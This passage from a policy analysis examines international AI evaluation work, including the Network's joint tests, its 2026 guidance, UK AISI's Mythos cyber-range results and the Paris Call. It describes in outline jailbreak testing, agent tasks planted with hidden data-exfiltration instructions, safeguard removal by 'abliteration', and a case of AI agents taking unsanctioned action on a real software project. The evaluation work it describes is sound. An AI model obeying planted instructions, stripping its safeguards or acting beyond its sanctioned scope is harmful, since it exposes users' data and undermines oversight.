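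All three numbers are legitimate, since they measure different things. The American figure is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one is closer to what a user might get without much effort. A government that saw only one of them could misjudge the model's performance by almost ten points.

The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all reasoning examples in the prompts were in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help prepare such tests.

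### Ten languages and an automated judge

The Network summarised its second exercise in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part, which used two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Gemma 2 27B from Google. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

Members translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Singapore ran every prompt on its own software, Moonshot. Another language model, the judge, then marked each response as acceptable or not, and people in the member institutes marked the responses in their own languages.

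Human markers judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, they were weaker in English than in several other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that these results come from a single run with few human markers.

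The more useful result was about the judge. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of Japanese responses and 15 percent of Telugu ones, but on less than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. Japan's figures for one model, on 400 responses about crime, privacy and intellectual property, show what this does to a score:

| Mark | Judge model | Human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, refuses the request | 67 | 152 |
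| Acceptable, does not refuse | 292 | 167 |
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

The judge accepted 359 of the first model's 400 responses, or about 90 percent, while the human markers accepted 319, or about 80 percent. The humans rejected all 41 responses that the judge rejected, plus 40 that it had passed. For the second model, the judge rejected 11 responses and the humans rejected 30. Who marks the responses therefore also affects the gap between the models, which is 7.5 percentage points by the judge's marks and almost 13 by the humans' marks.

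The judge most often missed responses that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one case, the user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, while the human marker thought the level of detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

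The human marks were not fully independent, because the markers could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided. This may have swayed some of them towards the judge's view, in which case the true disagreement between the markers and the judge was larger than recorded. Korea's four reviewers also disagreed with each other in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

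Translation also affected the results. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", so the request no longer sounded like a crime. In another Malay prompt, the English word "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise the word as English. Canada found that some copyright prompts no longer tested anything under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's poems, for example, have been out of copyright there since 2016. Overbeek's old warning about shared criteria for computer security applies here too, and language adds another problem.

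The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Britain led. It tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark, Cybench, and on one that France had developed for its own use, while Japan and Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on the prompts and other settings beforehand. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved much of the time members had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

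### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the tests on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

For the fraud and leak tests, the members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, having added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third type was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, for instance because two contacts had the same name. The tools were simulated, so a failed test could not hurt anyone.

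*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two models passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused or could not work the tools. About 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. With only 156 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too large to rank languages with similar scores.

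Judging was harder than in the second exercise. This time the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human markers. The better of the two models' verdicts differed from the humans' in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. For example, when an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask for more details, the humans failed it for having started, while a judge model might pass it because it had not finished.

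In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. One setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model gives the right next word a probability of 80 percent and a wrong one 20 percent at a temperature of 1, the split becomes roughly 94 to 6 at 0.5 and 67 to 33 at 2. A little randomness can help an agent find a new approach, but too much leads it to pursue pointless ones.

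One model did clearly worse at higher temperatures, while the other's performance hardly changed, possibly because its remaining settings already excluded unlikely words. In a separate trial on the fraud and leak tasks, Korea found no significant effect from varying another model's temperature between 0 and 1. Evaluators therefore cannot use one general rule to correct for temperature and have to report the setting they used.

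Other settings mattered less than the members expected. Neither removing one of the agent's tools nor adding instructions to reason made a significant difference. Doubling one model's allowance of text barely raised its success rate, even though the model had used up the original allowance on 81 percent of the harder puzzles that it failed.

The number of attempts changes a score much more if one success is enough to count a puzzle as solved. On about half of the 79 easier puzzles, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A model that averages 30 percent on a puzzle has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

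Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. Singapore and Korea have since tested agents in a separate bilateral exercise, and the Network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

### Who designed and who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues went through the reports on all three exercises and recorded what each member did:

| Member | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
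|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya marked Kiswahili responses in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give a country the ability to run one independently. Canada is rich but has a record similar to Kenya's, so money does not fully explain which institutes led. The reports do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

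The joint tests are good evidence of Singapore's expertise. Singapore has a small market and none of the leading developers, yet its staff designed the multilingual method, supplied the software and led the analysis. No large state had a rival method. But the testers did not need a company's permission to test a model that anyone could download, and the results did not require developers to change anything. Singapore's success shows what specialists can do when access is easy and large states have little at stake.

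Joint tests can use a large state's work even when that state does not take part. The United States was absent from the third exercise, but the cybersecurity tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared.

### The guidance of July 2026

In February 2026, after the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The Network (NAAIMES) published the full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, when the members met in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test models for governments or businesses. It covers only existing tests with automatic scoring. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, as well as studies of how much a model helps a person do something.

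Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. "Cyber risk" is too vague, for example, because a quiz about computer security does not necessarily show whether a model can break into a system. They should then check that a benchmark measures the intended ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

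For comparability, the Network recommends always scoring every model in the same way. Prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators should keep a prompt fixed if they want to know whether it works better with one model, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most that each can do. This guidance applies the lesson of the pilot's SQuAD2.0 scores.

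Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, creates a risk of its own. If evaluators keep adjusting a prompt until the score on a set of questions goes up, the prompt may fit only those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for first experiments,
- 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings,
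- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which evaluators do not look at until they have finished adjusting.

Setting questions aside for adjustment makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, about 25 remain for the final score. If the model gets 21 of them right, it scores 84 percent, but the statistically plausible range for similar questions is about 65 to 94 percent. With all 100 questions, a score of 83 percent would give a range of 74 to 89 percent. The Network calls the percentages for dividing the questions a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for adjustment.

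Evaluators should also keep complete logs, including everything the model received and wrote, the automated judge's reasoning, the model's version, the company that ran it, the exact code and every setting. With such logs, the three pilot teams could have found the cause of Singapore's low score sooner. Evaluators should read some of the transcripts themselves, because a model may have looked up the answers online or behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. They should also check a sample of the automated judge's marks against human ones.

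The guidance is sensible and clear, but it settles few difficult questions. It leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money can skip, and it sets no pass mark. It also does not yet cover the agents whose scores the members found hardest to agree on.

### American framework, British and Singaporean detail

The Network attributes the guidance to its members collectively. Britain probably coordinated the drafting, since UK AISI announced in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it would lead in turning the points of agreement into detailed documentation. Australia contributed through its own institute, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published by its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

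The main model for the text was NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmark tests that CAISI released for public comment shortly before the members published their points of agreement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests. This is a participant's account of its own influence, but the guidance supports it. The Network names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable of the documents it builds on, takes from it three principles for designing a test, and refers readers to it for more detail in almost every part of the guidance.

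British influence is clearest on elicitation. The Network uses this British term rather than the American draft's "performance optimisation", and it refers evaluators to a British protocol for dividing questions into three sets. It also recommends Inspect, the British institute's testing software, alongside Singapore's Moonshot, and cites a Singaporean handbook on testing applications. Much of its advice on logs comes from a joint paper by the British and American institutes.

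Britain and Singapore contributed methods they already had, and the adopted text includes them. But they did not have to persuade the United States, which wanted guidance of this kind and had written its own version first. Their position resembles that of the Swedish specialists who helped write requirements for database software under the Common Criteria, though Britain and Singapore did a larger share of the work.

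### Papers from Singapore, Canada and France

Individual members took up several of February's open questions in separate papers.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing a complete product with the same tools, filters and stored information that it will have in use. A language model may invent a historical date, while a customer-service program built on the same model may invent a refund policy or pay out the wrong refund. No universal pass mark exists, so evaluators can specify which failures they will not accept and compare everything else with an earlier version or with human performance.

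*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's ISED, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish their purpose, methods, settings and margins of error, and disclose any relationship with the developer. They should withhold questions about weapons, working jailbreak methods, and enough of each benchmark that developers cannot train their models on it. They can share more with trusted governments and the developers than with the public. Withholding this information would make some evaluations impossible for outsiders to check, which is a problem for small institutes that are not trusted recipients.

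France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power and staff to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They can then start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something. The EU AI Office wrote a fourth paper in the series. Canada argues that a standard report form should leave evaluators some room, but how flexible it should be is still unsettled.

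### From guidance to a formal standard

The Network's guidance is voluntary, and the Network cannot itself turn it into a formal international standard. Guidance usually becomes a standard through ISO and IEC, the private organisations that Büthe and Mattli studied. Their joint committee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, already has a series of documents, numbered 42119, on testing AI systems.

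The members of such a committee are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution or Enterprise Singapore. An AI institute that wants its method to become a standard must first persuade its national body to propose it. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree to start the work, and several must promise to send experts. The experts write a draft, and the countries comment on it. A later draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The process often takes about three years.

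Each country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's. If Büthe and Mattli are right, countries that arrive early with a finished method and an agreed position do best, and Singapore and Britain have both. But the US commerce secretary has told CAISI to help American industry develop voluntary standards, and CAISI can bring NIST AI 800-2 to the same committee through the American national body. The field also changes a lot in three years, so a formal standard is more likely to last if it covers record-keeping and the checking of automated judges than if it names particular benchmarks or settings.

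ISO standards are voluntary, like the Network's guidance, but they have more legal weight. World Trade Organization rules require governments, with some exceptions, to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations.

The Network's own members have made the clearest use of its methods so far, carrying over lessons and software from one exercise to the next. The guidance also overlaps with European rules, because developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them. But the code came out in July 2025, a year before the guidance, so developers who follow it are not applying the Network's text.

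## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise that depends on access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates the Network, which ran its joint tests on models that anyone can download. The Institute also tests the most capable commercial models, often before the public can use them, and developers have fixed their products in response to its findings. No other AI institute in a middle power has a better claim to influence through expertise. But developers provide their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 a request from the White House interrupted the Institute's access.

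### Money, recruits and software

The institute began as a task force in April 2023 and became permanent after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA, an American think tank, that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and good recruits.

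Several of those recruits came from the companies whose models the institute tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Adam Beaumont, interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors.

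The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, far more than Canada's institute gets, and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 leading models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute also built Inspect, the free testing software that the Network's guidance recommends. An evaluator who uses Inspect supplies a set of tasks with their correct outcomes, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them (the prompt, the tools, the number of tries) and a "scorer" that marks the results. The software runs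 the tasks and logs every step. A second institute can run the same files on the same model, which makes it easier to avoid the kind of mismatch that lowered Singapore's score by more than six points in the Network's pilot.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use Inspect. Their use is voluntary, so it is good evidence that the software is useful. It is weaker evidence that Britain influences their conclusions, because they still choose their own tasks and decide what counts as a bad result.

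The institute has since released optstop, a tool that spends more attempts on the tasks where a model's score is still uncertain. If a model solves a task about half the time, evaluators need roughly 96 attempts to estimate its success rate to within 10 percentage points, but about 18 are enough if it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Running every task the same number of times therefore wastes a lot of computing time on tasks whose results are already clear.

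### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later alarmed bank supervisors, and withheld it from general release. According to CEPA, the UK AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access to the model to assess its safety, and it published its findings within a week. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

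In the first kind, called capture the flag, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Retrieving the text proves that the attack worked, so no judge is needed to score it. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at the expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

Real attacks combine many of the skills that these tasks test separately, so the second kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

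Long attacks are hard because errors accumulate. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps and cannot recover from a failure. With a 90 percent chance per step, it would finish only about 3 percent of its attempts (0.9^32). To finish 30 percent, it would need a 96 percent chance per step. Real models can retry a step, so these figures only illustrate how much reliability a full attack requires.

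Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. The test made Mythos look weaker than it was because the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. But the test also made Mythos look stronger, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

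Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic had already restricted Mythos when it announced the model, so the evaluation was not the cause. The evaluation did give other governments an outside measurement when most had only the developer's claims, and it came with advice to organisations to install security updates, limit who can log in and keep records of activity. It is difficult to show that anyone acted on this advice, particularly as Anthropic's own warnings were circulating at the same time.

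The clearest effect was on the institute's own tests. The institute announced that future ranges would include active defenders, and it soon needed them. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Once a model can finish both ranges, they are much less useful for measuring its successors.

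The institute also had to raise its estimate of how fast models were improving at hacking. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raised the estimated yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

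### Repairs before release

The institute had a more direct effect on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let people use the model to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing it to the public.

In this kind of work, the institute's staff try to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. When they succeed, they show the company how they did it. The company then tries to repair the weakness and reports back, as an institute staff member explained in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This way, the company can make repairs before other people have had a chance to find the same weakness.

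The GPT-5 case is strong evidence of the institute's influence. British specialists found specific faults, and OpenAI, an American company, changed its product in response, though British law did not require it to. But OpenAI already wanted safeguards that worked. A disagreement over an expensive repair or a delayed release would be a harder test of influence. Neither CEPA nor the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which praises the institute's part in fixing such faults, describes a disagreement of this kind.

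The repairs have not made models secure either. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The institute can tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but it cannot order the developer to delay a release until they improve.

### Seventeen days without access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

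The US government gave two reasons, neither of which was a complaint about the institute's work. One official told Politico that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure that American computer systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

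The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American position on international AI safety, but the reports do not establish why the administration changed course. It may have valued the British tests or wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally.

This was market power as these cases define it, because the United States controlled access to the leading firms, and it did not need a law to use that power. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bradley told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" and traced it to the Five Eyes, the intelligence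 alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partnership did not prevent the September request, although it may have helped to end it quickly.

No British law requires AI companies to cooperate with the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons report, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share new models, disclose incidents or act when the institute judges a model less safe than they do. The committee's list of ten gaps in the British system includes the lack of a legal right of access and of a power to restrict or halt a release. Chi Onwurah, the chair of another committee, had already written to the government in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and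 ARIA governance*, 2026).

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as it is for medicines. This would probably give the institute access to most models that companies want to sell there. But it would be less useful for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not put on general sale. Companies could also respond by releasing their models later in Britain. The Commons committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, a British law could at most keep that model off the British market.

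The institute has more influence over its own government. At the end of November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI risks. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that he has since promised to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. He was also under pressure because a cyberattack had just hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits.

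### What other national institutes can obtain

If CEPA is right that Britain's institute was the only foreign one to get access to Mythos in April, the institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France did not get it. Most governments were still excluded in early June, according to Chatham House. These institutes can test a commercial model once it goes on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it. They also have to test it with its safeguards on, so if the model refuses to help with an attack, they may not learn whether it could have helped.

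AI safety institutes can test downloadable models as thoroughly as they like, as Singapore and Japan did in the Network's exercises, but these models tend to lag behind the leading closed ones. In 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. An institute that could test only downloadable models would discover new dangers late, although it could still warn its government before most criminals were able to use the same capabilities for free.

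The five countries are not in identical positions:

- France may benefit from access that the European Union obtains. By June Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. The memorandum was about evaluation methods, and it did not bring Japan into the first group with access to Mythos.
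- Canada is in the Five Eyes and had no access in April either.
- Singapore and South Korea have neither an EU-wide regulator nor membership of that alliance to help them.

Britain, which got access to Mythos, was both a member of the intelligence alliance and skilled at designing tests. Neither was enough alone, since Canada and Australia were also in the alliance and Singapore was also skilled at designing tests, but none of them got access. Britain also had a much larger budget, staff whom the companies already knew, and a leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, in London. With only one success, it is impossible to say how much each of these advantages mattered. Expertise was probably necessary, since companies gain little from showing an unreleased model to people who cannot find its faults.

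### American and European authorities

Other bodies now also have expertise, authority or both:

| Body | How it gets models | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with companies | Tell the company, advise the British government, publish |
| US government testers | Voluntary cooperation, backed by White House pressure | Advise an administration that can press companies to limit access |
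| EU AI Office | Legal powers over models on the EU market | Require changes or withdrawal; fines |
| Private evaluators inside companies | Invitation from the company | Tell the company, publish with some redactions |

The US government's civilian tester is CAISI, the centre inside NIST that supplied much of the Network's guidance. Since June 2026 the government has also run a classified process for measuring what models can do. An executive order that month asked developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and Chatham House notes that some companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer test period.

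The United States can therefore get most of what Britain gets, and has a better claim on the companies. But the British institute can produce results that other countries can read, which the classified American process cannot. CEPA observes that governments do not want to rely on secret American assessments any more than on the companies' own claims. The two countries also continue to share work, as they did on Kimi K3, although neither needed a company's cooperation to test that model because it can be downloaded.

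Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so the offer of Mythos two months earlier came from negotiation rather than an order. The powers cover models on the EU market, so a company that fears them can delay its European launch.

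The AI Office has a legal right of access to models, which the British institute lacks, but it also needs people who know how to use that access. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which suggests that its own staff may not be enough. The British institute has more experience of pre-release testing, and British methods and software could be useful to the AI Office. The office has already run cybersecurity tests with Britain, but no law links the two bodies.

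### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest competitors are private organisations that work inside the developers. After several company heads called for such arrangements, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, control over what they publish, protection from retaliation, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to invite several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

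In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

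These terms partly meet the letter's conditions. But the letter's signatories included the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, so some had an interest in the arrangement they recommended. The company still chooses whom to admit and can presumably decline to renew an agreement. The signatories themselves called for rules to be codified and enforced, and they saw embedded evaluators as a complement to wider oversight.

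Embedded evaluators can learn things that testing a finished model can't reveal, such as how a company trains its models, how its staff use them before release, and what happened when something went wrong. They may also be the better specialists on some subjects. CEPA names METR for tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help, and Apollo for deception. On these questions, a company that already has good embedded evaluators has less need of a government institute.

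National institutes keep an advantage in tests that depend on secret information. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators need to know which steps are difficult and which information is dangerous, and governments classify much of that knowledge. CEPA says the institutes can play an important role in safety evaluations because they have access to such information. A public institute can also warn the people who run hospitals or power grids, and ministers can question its staff. However, the British institute has credibility problems of its own, because in July 2026 AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action that affected a real software project.

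The private evaluators will therefore probably take over part of the institute's work without replacing it. They are a greater threat to smaller institutes, which have less secret knowledge to offer and have not yet built a record with the companies. A developer that already gives METR, an American agency and the British institute access to its models has little reason to do the same for Canada or South Korea unless a law requires it. CEPA warns that companies could otherwise face a patchwork of overlapping tests. But if the smaller institutes rely on other evaluators' reports, they need enough skill to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the new access produces useful results.

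Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute should prepare for a future in which it cannot count on early access to models. They propose that it help set the requirements private evaluators must meet before they test AI for critical British infrastructure, with the national accreditation service certifying those that qualify. They also want it to do more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Little of this would require access to unreleased American models. But advising on requirements for private firms would take the institute beyond its present role in security research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

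## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the dispute over what middle powers can achieve

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to support independent evaluation of their models. The promise was part of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Six governments signed the declaration on the first day, none of them a dominant power in AI. The companies' promise is voluntary and carefully qualified, so the British institute and its counterparts still depend on their consent. Researchers and officials also disagree about whether middle powers can influence how American and Chinese companies build AI at all, or should instead concentrate on protecting themselves from the results.

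### What the signatories promised

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. The framework would focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control or act against their developers' intentions.

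The signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions, but they give it no task, deadline or money. Its July 2026 guidance would cover only some of the work because it leaves out agents and safeguards, which matter most for hacking and loss of control.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, results, and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A small institute could then repeat tests that it could not have designed itself. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive". Governments most need to compare results about biological weapons and hacking, which companies and security agencies are also most likely to withhold.

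Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already gives METR and the British institute access can therefore keep this promise without offering anything to Canada or Norway. Another clause commits the signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Its effect depends on each country having such standards and an authority able to enforce them, and most countries with an AI institute have not given the institute that power.

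The developers' most concrete promise is to build mechanisms that can stop models within their control, including during training and internal use. This cannot cover a model that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, developers only acknowledged the danger that users will remove the safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which means finding and removing the internal signal that makes a model refuse a request.

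The signatories want faster warnings about incidents and a shared way of classifying them, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. She also pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. In this respect it is weaker than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which the Paris signatories cite. In those commitments, made at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies each promised to define their own level of intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay below it.

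The published versions of the Paris text differ by one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it. This may be a drafting error, and no specific commitment depends on it. Still, verification would mean checking whether developers have done what they claim, which is the work an independent institute could do best.

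### Who signed and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The declaration stayed open to other signatories. On 10 November the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but the government had dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI and gave no reason.

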